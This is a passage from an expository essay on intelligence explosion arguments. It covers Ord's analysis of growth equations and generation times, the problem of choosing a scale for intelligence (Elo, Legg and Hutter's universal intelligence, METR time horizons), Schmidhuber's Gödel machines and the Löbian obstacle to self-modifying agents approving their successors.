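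Ord describes how A × log A could arise, though it may look like an even stranger coincidence than an exponent of exactly 1. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because ideas spread weakly among them, their total contribution is A × log A. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil used the same reasoning about networks, in which n users each gain a value of log n. Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow zone.

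Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity would differ little in practice from growth that does. If the nth doubling of A took 1/n years, A would double 82 times in the first five years and more than 12,000 times in the first ten, when it would have over 3,700 digits. Some physical limit would have stopped its growth long before then.

The blow-up condition also depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, which nobody can measure. If improvement is proportional to A² until A has grown a trillionfold, and proportional to A from then on, there is no singularity, but anyone measuring before the change would have reason to expect one. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of f, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for it.

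### Steps that take time

In all these equations, A feeds back on itself at every instant, but real designers have to finish an improvement and use it before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough to ignore, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

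The length of the steps greatly changes the result. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If every improvement instead takes a full year and adds A², A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A is finite on every date. If each step took a month and added a twelfth of A², A would be about 6.9 at the end of the first year.

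If the steps have a fixed length, no choice of f(A) can produce a singularity, because by any date the loop has completed only finitely many steps, each adding a finite amount. The same is true if the steps vary in length but never become shorter than some positive minimum. Super-exponential growth, which always leads to a singularity under the power law, therefore never does so with steps like these.

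Ord therefore treats the generation time as a separate quantity. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the improvement it adds. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity. This is the boundlessness condition.

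A singularity requires both conditions. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips end before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements don't add up to infinity, A never grows without bound, however many trips there are. Now suppose that both conditions hold, and let t* be the total time. A then passes every finite level before t*, which is what singular growth means, because finitely many trips take A past any given level and those trips end before t*.

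The theorem also explains Moravec's discovery that a speed explosion doesn't require speed to double with every generation. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the generation times are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the sum is finite and there is a singularity.

Meeting one condition, however easily, doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord demonstrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after about two years, but there is no singularity because the times don't have a finite sum. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This leads to a singularity after 100.6 years, but in the first 100 years A rises by only about 516. The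 first process is more worrying, even though it has no singularity.

### A floor of one month

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign its scaffold, the surrounding program through which it works, in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better pretraining process, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months, and designing a successor to the current method of printing the most advanced chips could take decades.

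The simplified Solomonoff series shows what a minimum would do. In the right-hand column below, no doubling can take less than one month.

| Speed (start = 1) | Month reached without a floor | Month reached with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 128 | 47.625 | 48.5 |

The columns are identical for almost four years. At month 48, speed with the floor is 64 times its starting value instead of infinite. It then doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of 4,096-fold a year, and by month 60 it has reached 262,144 times its starting value. The floor removes the singularity, but growth is still not gradual.

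A model of cities in Sandberg's survey has a similar limit. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, which would lead to a singularity if resources were unlimited. In the model, shortages cause a collapse first unless new innovations raise the limits. Growth can continue only as long as people keep producing such innovations at shorter and shorter intervals.

Ord considers it quite plausible that AI will progress in several phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it eventually levels off as improvements run out. This assumes that each generation improves A by the same percentage. If each generation added the same amount instead, growth would be linear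 once generation times reached their minimum.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that takes one month and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two months and quadruples it. If each trip through a one-month loop brought a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time could shrink towards zero without any singularity. A falling doubling time therefore indicates super-exponential growth, but it doesn't show whether the loop is getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining.

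He doesn't offer the theorem as reassurance. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but ten years of progress would fit into one year and many of the dangers would remain.

### More labour, no more intelligence

When A doubles in the software models, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast, but the researchers don't become more intelligent. Ord therefore considers "labour explosion" a more precise name for this than "efficiency explosion", and the explosion of intelligence itself remains unmodelled.

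The step L = C × A makes sense only because A measures efficiency. If A measured intelligence, the equation would imply that one system with twice the intelligence can always replace two of the original systems. Nobody has established such a ratio, and Yudkowsky's remark that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual work suggests a fixed ratio may not exist.

Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever this brought faster progress. This is reasonable if the models are right about labour. But Jones's equation, with λ above zero, implies that enough researchers of a given ability can produce any rate of progress. A million copies of a mediocre physicist might never have found general relativity. If some discovery requires a better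 mind than any available, more copies won't produce it, and the labour explosion could stall at a level that the equation predicts it will pass. The supposed lower bound would then be too high.

An equation for intelligence would have to give the intelligence of the best system that AI researchers can build, based on how intelligent they are, how many of them there are and how much time they have. Chalmers's G′ accounts for the researchers' intelligence but not their number or time, while the software models account for number and time but hold intelligence fixed. Combining them would require a numerical measure of intelligence. Ord's theorem cannot provide one, because it applies equally well to anything that grows in steps, including a savings account.

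## On what scale would intelligence be measured?

Chalmers's argument, like Ord's equations, requires a numerical measure of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

Suppose people score 2 on some test, and AI systems start at the same score and double it every year. We could also report the base-two logarithm of each score, or one minus its reciprocal.

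| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Reaches 100 times the human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | after 7 years |
| Logarithm of the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | after 99 years |
| One minus the reciprocal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 | never |

All three rows show the same machines in the same order. But the score grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and one minus the score's reciprocal levels off just below 1. If superintelligence means 100 times the human value, the machines reach it after 7 years in the top row, after 99 years in the middle row and never in the bottom row. Whether returns diminish also depends on the row, since the yearly gains double in the top row and halve in the bottom one.

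Chalmers's version, which uses a self-amplifying capacity G, has the same weakness. G amplifies itself only if doubling a system's G at least doubles the G of the systems it can create. Any scale that ranks systems correctly counts as a measure of G, so the same systems can meet this condition on one scale and fail it on another. Suppose that a system scoring 2 can create one scoring 4, and a system scoring 4 can create one scoring 8. Doubling the creator's score doubles its creation's score, so the condition holds. If each score is replaced by its base-2 logarithm, the creators score 1 and 2, and their creations score 2 and 3. Doubling the creator's score now multiplies its creation's score by only 1.5, so the condition fails.

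Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. This excludes silly scales, but our intuitions are mostly about order. Almost everyone would agree that people are more intelligent than dogs, but few would say by what factor. IQ scores don't help, because psychologists base them on how a person compares with other people, and a score of 140 does not mean twice as much of anything as a score of 70.

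In a 2009 post on Rationally Speaking, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++ without measuring intelligence quantitatively. He is right about AI++, but telling AI from AI+ requires only a ranking.

### Chess ratings

All three rows of the table have close counterparts in chess. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the usual measure of a chess player, is the logarithm of a more fundamental number, the player's strength. If Anna has three times Ben's strength, the odds that she beats him are three to one. Every tenfold increase in strength adds 400 Elo points.

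A chess program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its strength grows exponentially. If strength is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, leaving draws aside, it grows by 26 percent a year. The program's chance of beating an opponent who started at the same rating and has not improved rises from 50 percent to 91 percent after ten years and 99 percent after twenty, and can hardly rise further. Ord finds it unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as exponential or linear.

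This weakens some of the evidence for diminishing returns. Yudkowsky noted that exponential growth in computing power brings only steady gains in a chess program's rating. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to the rating, it raises strength by 41 percent, so returns diminish in both rating and strength. If each doubling adds more than about 120 points, it more than doubles strength, so returns diminish in rating but increase in strength.

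Chess strength has a clear meaning because it predicts who will win. A scale of intelligence would also have to predict something, and for Good's argument the obvious candidate is the quality of the machines a system can build.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to put every possible system on one scale. They defined intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

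Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
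- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice, change its guess and collect more reward.

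Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that receives rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 in them scores about 0.091, while a specialist that receives 0, 0 and 1 scores about 0.001. Because simpler environments have more weight, Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue, which could only play chess, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

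They base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

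Υ is a cardinal measure that covers both people and machines, which Chalmers's induction and the growth equations lack. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) credits Υ with showing that it is possible to formalize an abstract measure of intelligence. But using Υ to formulate an intelligence explosion is difficult for several reasons.

### Why the measure does not fit the argument

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They point out that mathematicians have an exact definition of a random sequence, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. They suggest estimating Υ by testing agents in a random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating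 real agents directly. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, and wonder whether some learning programs might come close to a person's score.

Uncomputability need not prevent anyone from proving a theorem about an intelligence explosion, since mathematicians prove many theorems about quantities that no program can compute. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the reference machine changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

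Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's intelligence score. Given a very intelligent agent, they consider an environment that gives no reward ever again to any agent that starts with the same action, and full reward forever to any agent that starts with a different one. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. The intelligent agent then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is also a reference machine that brings its score as close as desired to the maximum.

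They call such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to single out the natural machines by comparing how easily universal computers can simulate one another, but his equations had no solution.

The dependence on a reference machine is a worse problem than the one with logarithms, because taking logarithms leaves the order of the machines unchanged, while changing the reference machine can reverse it. The scores of successive machines might rise steadily on one version of Υ and fall on another. Until researchers agree on a reference machine, they cannot use Υ to determine whether one machine is more intelligent than its maker.

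The weights create another problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* notes that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but those with 100 bits or fewer determine nearly all of an agent's score. AI research is presumably a complex environment. If its shortest description had 1,000 bits, a system that went from useless to perfect at it would gain at most 2^(−1000), which has about 300 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. A system that became a better learner in general would gain more, but nearly all of the gain would come from simple environments rather than from AI research.

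Υ also has a ceiling. Leike and Hutter show that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that no computer could run. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, calculated with the same weights as Υ. If people scored 0.5 and each machine scored 10 percent more than its maker, the eighth machine would have to score more than 1, so Chalmers's sequence would stop at the seventh machine at the latest.

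With a suitably symmetric choice of weights, an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half on Υ, and AIXI, the best possible agent, scores less than twice that. Few people would accept that the best possible agent is less than twice as intelligent as one that acts at random. The ratio of two scores on Υ has an exact meaning, but not the one the argument for an explosion requires.

### Can intelligence explode below a ceiling?

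In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what an intelligence explosion could mean if there is a most intelligent agent. He distinguishes an explosion from an "intelligence singularity", in which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Intelligence measured by Υ has a maximum, so it cannot reach a singularity. Whether an explosion is still possible depends on how far below that maximum people are, which nobody knows.

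Hutter uses games to show how a ceiling works. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, programs would soon play perfectly, and faster computers could not improve them. Perfect play exists in chess too, but finding it would mean following every line to the end of the game, which is hopeless in practice. Chess programs could therefore keep approaching the ceiling without reaching it.

Suppose that perfect chess has a score of 1 and that the best program's score at time t is t, so it becomes perfect at time 1. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and its score becomes infinite at time 1. Bostrom's formula gives the same curve when recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, but here the curve comes from the change of scale alone.

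Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. Perfect play, with a score of 1, seems to him 1,000 times as intelligent as play with a score of 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent. This is an appeal to intuition, and he also sees a case for the stretched scale. Among agents close to the ceiling, a tiny advantage on Υ might decide which survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race. If so, the stretched scale would be the better guide to what happens. He doubts that people are already close to the ceiling but can't rule it out.

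Hutter also examines Chalmers's assumption that speed and intelligence are independent. He imagines a society of simulated minds running on ever faster computers. If everything in their world speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the activity speed up until they can no longer follow it. It might eventually look to them like random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks like noise. Speed could therefore explode without anyone observing an explosion of intelligence.

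If an agent speeds up but its environment does not, the agent has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions, but it receives less information for every hour of its own thinking. If only the environment speeds up, the agent's decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned. Hutter suspects that an agent can learn only so much from limited information, however long it thinks, and can use only so much information if its thinking is limited. If the extra computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones, no individual becomes more intelligent, and it isn't obvious that the society does.

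Speed is hard to separate from intelligence. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it is doubtful that the faster one is more intelligent. But many search and planning programs give better answers when they have more computing power, so a faster computer makes them better at their task. Chalmers's assumption works for the first case, but he would need another rule to decide how much of the improvement in the second case counts as intelligence.

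### Efficiency at learning

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not consider it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of capabilities efficiently. On this view, we should measure capability per unit of input, such as training data, built-in knowledge or computing power.

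The two definitions often rank systems the same way when the systems differ in how much data they need. If one program masters a game after 100 practice rounds and another needs a million, the quick learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. It will usually score higher on Υ too, because the slow learner misses rewards while it practises. The definitions give different results when systems differ in how much computing they need. If engineers halve the computing a system needs without changing anything it does, its Υ stays the same but its capability per unit of computing doubles. If intelligence is measured by this kind of efficiency, the "efficiency explosion" of recent economic models might partly be an intelligence explosion, although Ord does not count it as one.

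Measuring efficiency doesn't avoid the problem of scale, because dividing capability by input requires a cardinal measure of capability. Suppose that one chess program learns to play 400 points above a beginner from 100 practice games, and another learns to play 800 points above a beginner from 400 games. In rating points per game, the first program is twice as efficient (4 against 2). But if we measure capability as a multiple of the beginner's strength, the order reverses, because the programs are 10 and 100 times as strong as the beginner, which is 0.1 per game for the first and 0.25 for the second.

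Researchers are not close to agreeing on a definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still compares Legg and Hutter's definition with Pei Wang's, which defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter had already argued that mentioning limited resources in the definition is either superfluous or wrong. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on whether to divide by the inputs, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each capability.

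### What survives a change of scale

Whether growth is singular, meaning that it passes every finite level before a certain date, is less sensitive to the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either of them grows without bound, the other does too. A score and its logarithm are similar in this sense. If the score's growth is singular, its base-2 logarithm passes 1,000 when the score passes 2^1000, which happens before the date of the singularity, and the same reasoning works for any other level. Growth that is singular on one measure is therefore singular on every similar measure, with the same date. Exponential growth may not stay exponential on a similar measure, as the table showed, and the same is true of super-exponential growth.

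The exponents in growth equations also change with the scale. If dA/dt = A² and we measure the square of A, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5. If we measure its square root, the exponent rises to 3. All three exponents are above 1, and all three equations predict a singularity on the same date. Ord's condition on generation times doesn't depend on the measure, because it concerns only how long each cycle of improvement takes.

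This is an advance, but it has limited practical use. Take a score of 1/(1 − t), with t in years, which becomes infinite at the end of the first year. Its base-two logarithm becomes infinite at the same moment, but is only 10 about nine hours before then, and 20 half a minute before. No real machine would reach an infinite score, and the two curves look very different until shortly before that moment.

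A measure with an upper bound is never similar to one without. The intelligence of the same machines could reach infinity in finite time on an unbounded measure but rise only slightly on Υ, which is bounded. We would then have to ask whether the infinite value reflects something about the machines or is only a result of the scale chosen.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics to deal with such cases. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole with an infinity at its event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. It took physicists decades to establish that this was a "coordinate singularity", an artefact of how he had described positions, which disappears in other coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is an "essential singularity", which no change of coordinates removes.

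Reliability is a simple example of a coordinate singularity in AI. Suppose a system performs one task a minute. If it gets 99 percent of them right, it makes a mistake every 100 minutes on average, and if it gets 99.9 percent right, every 1,000 minutes. If it gets all of them right, the mean time between failures is infinite, but the percentage of correct answers is only 100. Perfect reliability may be rare, but it isn't paradoxical, so an improvement loop could reach infinity on some measures without breaking any law of physics.

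Computing efficiency might also become infinite while intelligence stays finite. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would make current designs excel at every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance might level off where no such check exists.

The distinction is harder to apply to intelligence in general. Physicists can determine which infinities are essential by calculating the curvature of space and time in ways that give the same answer in any coordinates. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for intelligence. We can recognize the artefact in the case of reliability only because we already understand both scales.

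### Infinite time horizons

Ord's warning applies to one of the most widely used measures of general AI capability, the time horizon published by the evaluation organization METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. Unlike most benchmark scores, the time horizon has a natural unit, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one.

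Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures. In a simple model, a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If that chance is 10 percent, the system's horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 1 percent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1 percent it is 693 hours. Reducing the chance from 0.1 percent to zero makes the horizon infinite, although it removes fewer mistakes than either of the earlier improvements.

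An infinite horizon would therefore mean only that the system could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long the task. METR could not observe this with its current tests because they include no task longer than 16 hours. More importantly, the system might still be bad at things the tests don't cover, such as continuing to learn, learning from few examples or being creative. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power. Ord also does not expect rising horizons to bring generation times rapidly towards zero, because a horizon measures the length of task a system can complete, not how quickly the system completes it.

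## Can a program prove that its successor will be better?

A program with an exactly defined goal can choose between its present code and one proposed replacement by establishing which would achieve more of that goal, without needing a scale of intelligence. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, used this comparison to design a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

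### How a Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer with a single life, divided into separate time steps. The length of this life may be unknown in advance, and the machine's own actions may extend it. The machine receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and sends outputs that can affect its surroundings. Its utility at any moment is the expected total reward from then until the end of its life. Computation uses up time steps, so a slow search for improvements leaves less time to benefit from them.

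The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, good or bad. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

Proofs have to start from axioms, and the initial program contains six groups of them:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the contents of the memory.
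- Reward axioms state which inputs count as rewards and what each computation or action costs.
- Environment axioms state whatever the designer knows about how the surroundings respond.
- Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
- Initial-state axioms list what is in the memory at the start, including the program itself.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

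A program can contain a full description of itself, although this may seem circular. For example, one can write a program that prints its own text.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, which write the proofs. Each technique has a probability, which is lower for longer techniques. The search runs in phases, and in phase *i* a technique with probability P runs for 2ⁱ × P steps, if that is at least one step. A technique that needs 1,000 steps and has a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20, when it finishes its proof. By then the searcher has run up to about two million steps across all the techniques, roughly 2,000 times as many as the successful one needed.

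Schmidhuber proves that this factor does not grow as the problems get harder, and in that sense the search is optimal. But a technique a thousandth as probable would have a factor of about two million. He expects the machine to reduce such delays by rewriting its own proof searcher.

The machine rewrites itself when its proof searcher proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. This theorem states that switching to a particular new program at time *t* would bring more utility than keeping the current one. The time *t* must be slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If enough time is left, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

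In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial learning algorithm begins with a very long set-up phase that yields no reward, although the machine could get the maximum reward just by pressing a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should stop preparing and press the lever. The proof only has to establish which option has the higher utility, without calculating either utility.

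### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof takes a few lines. The alternative to switching now is to keep running the present program, and the utility of doing so already accounts for any better rewrite it would find later.

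Suppose a machine earns one point per job, needs 100 steps for each, and has a million steps left. Its proof searcher finds a rewrite that takes 5,000 steps to install, halves the time per job and deletes the searcher. The machine would then finish 19,900 jobs instead of 10,000. But suppose the present program would soon find another rewrite that cuts the time to 10 steps per job. Waiting would then allow nearly 100,000 jobs, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it.

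A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what the present program would otherwise go on to do, so a far better rewrite that the searcher would never find doesn't count against it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite, that the gain will be large, or that one rewrite will lead to another. A machine that once saved 1 percent of its running time and then never changed again would be consistent with the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

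Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, but his conclusion also requires them to be true. Axioms that give a robot's battery twice its real capacity can be consistent, yet a machine could use them to prove that a disastrous rewrite is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber admits another limit, which comes from Gödel. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, as well as those whose proofs would take too long. Schmidhuber doesn't think this should worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That is doubtful, since programmers adopt new software every day because it did better in tests, without proving anything.

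### Why a program cannot vouch for its own proofs

A further difficulty arises when the new program would also act on proofs. Imagine a program that controls the gates of a dam. It may take an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe, meaning that the water will stay below 10 metres. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The program is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule and use the same T. There seems to be an easy argument for approving it:

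1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

People who trust ZFC would accept this argument, but the program has to carry it out inside T, where the second step fails because of a theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T also proves S.

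The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence, L, which states "if T proves L, then S is true". Gödel's methods guarantee that there is such a sentence. The argument then goes as follows:

- If T proves L, T can also prove that it does so. With L, this gives a proof of S. T is strong enough to establish all this itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
- By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Together, these give "if T proves L, then S is true".
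- That sentence is L, so T has now proved L. It can also verify that it has done so.
- L and the fact that T proves L together give S.

If S is "0 = 1", the assumption is in effect that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

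To approve the successor, the dam program would need the second step for every action the successor might choose, including opening all the gates during a flood. For that action, T would have to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe." By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the action is safe, which is false. So if T proves only true things, it cannot prove the second step for this action, and the program cannot use this argument to approve its successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

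This is the Löbian obstacle, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) described for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The paper called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. A program can avoid the obstacle if it can work out in advance everything its successor will do and prove each action safe, but then it has to do all of the successor's reasoning itself.

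### Does the obstacle stop a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) that Gödel machines run into the obstacle too. They study a simpler program with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester" that may be clever but that nobody fully trusts. The program follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this program does at least as well as the fallback.

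The program can't use this reasoning to approve a successor with the same design and formal system. If T could prove the correctness of its own proofs that suggestions are at least as good as the successor's fallback, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as that fallback. The fallback would then have to be the worst available policy, whereas a designer wants a good one.

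A Gödel machine has an additional problem because its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. To prove that a rewrite is better than waiting, it has to prove something about what it would do if it waited, which depends on its own later proofs. But it can't prove that its axioms are consistent, and inconsistent axioms would let it prove the target theorem for any rewrite. It therefore can't rule out that waiting would lead it, by luck, to the best possible rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can never prove that a rewrite is strictly better than waiting.

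This seems slightly too strong. In the lever example, no future policy can earn more, even by luck, than pressing the lever from now on, so the machine doesn't need to know what it would do if it waited. But few real tasks have a known maximum that a simple program can reach. For other tasks the objection is serious, and Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't answer it, because the theorem only describes what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem. He also writes, correctly, that such a proof automatically covers all later self-modifications that the present one affects, which is why the proof is so hard to find.

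### Too much trust

We could try to solve the problem by adding an axiom to T which states that everything the extended system proves is true. We can write such an axiom, but by Löb's theorem the extended system then proves every statement, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what can go wrong, which they call the procrastination paradox.

The agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will eventually get pressed. In both cases the button gets pressed, so it is fine to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

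An agent using ordinary ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that its later self will have a proof of it. It therefore presses the button at once. The restriction that blocks this faulty argument also prevents a program from approving a good successor, so a repair has to permit more trust than ZFC does, but not enough to let the argument through.

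### Trusting a weaker system

The simplest repair is to give each program a stronger formal system than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ with the additional principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and so on. There is no conflict with Löb's theorem, because no system endorses its own proofs. If the first dam program uses T₃, its descendants might look like this:

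| Generation | Formal system | Systems whose proofs it can endorse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂, T₁ and T₀ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | none |

The first program can now complete the argument for approving the second, because the second will act only on proofs in T₂, and T₃ includes the principle that whatever T₂ proves is true. The second can approve the third in the same way, and the third the fourth. The fourth can't approve another program that acts on proofs, so the line ends after three rewrites. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the first agent uses T₇ and the line ends after seven.

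A designer could start with T₁₀₀₀, but at one rewrite a day the sequence would end in less than three years. The descendants would control dams at least as well as the first program, and because ZFC is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics, the last one could be much faster and more capable. But it could not approve a successor, and recursive self-improvement requires that ability.

### Vingean reflection

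In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares named the general problem after Vinge, who claimed that we can't foresee what a greater intelligence will do. Vingean reflection is an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), such an agent has to reason about its successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

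This requirement excludes the usual model of a rational agent, which calculates the expected utility of every option and so has to know what its successors would do. A formal proof can support a conclusion about everything a successor might do without listing those actions, as in the dam example. Fallenstein and Soares chose proofs because they considered them the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, though they don't expect real AI systems to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

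Their 2014 paper describes a more promising repair than the chain of weaker systems. Fallenstein had shown that there is an infinite sequence of formal systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves only true statements and can endorse certain proofs of the next. Because the indices now go up instead of down, each agent can approve a successor without the sequence ever running out.

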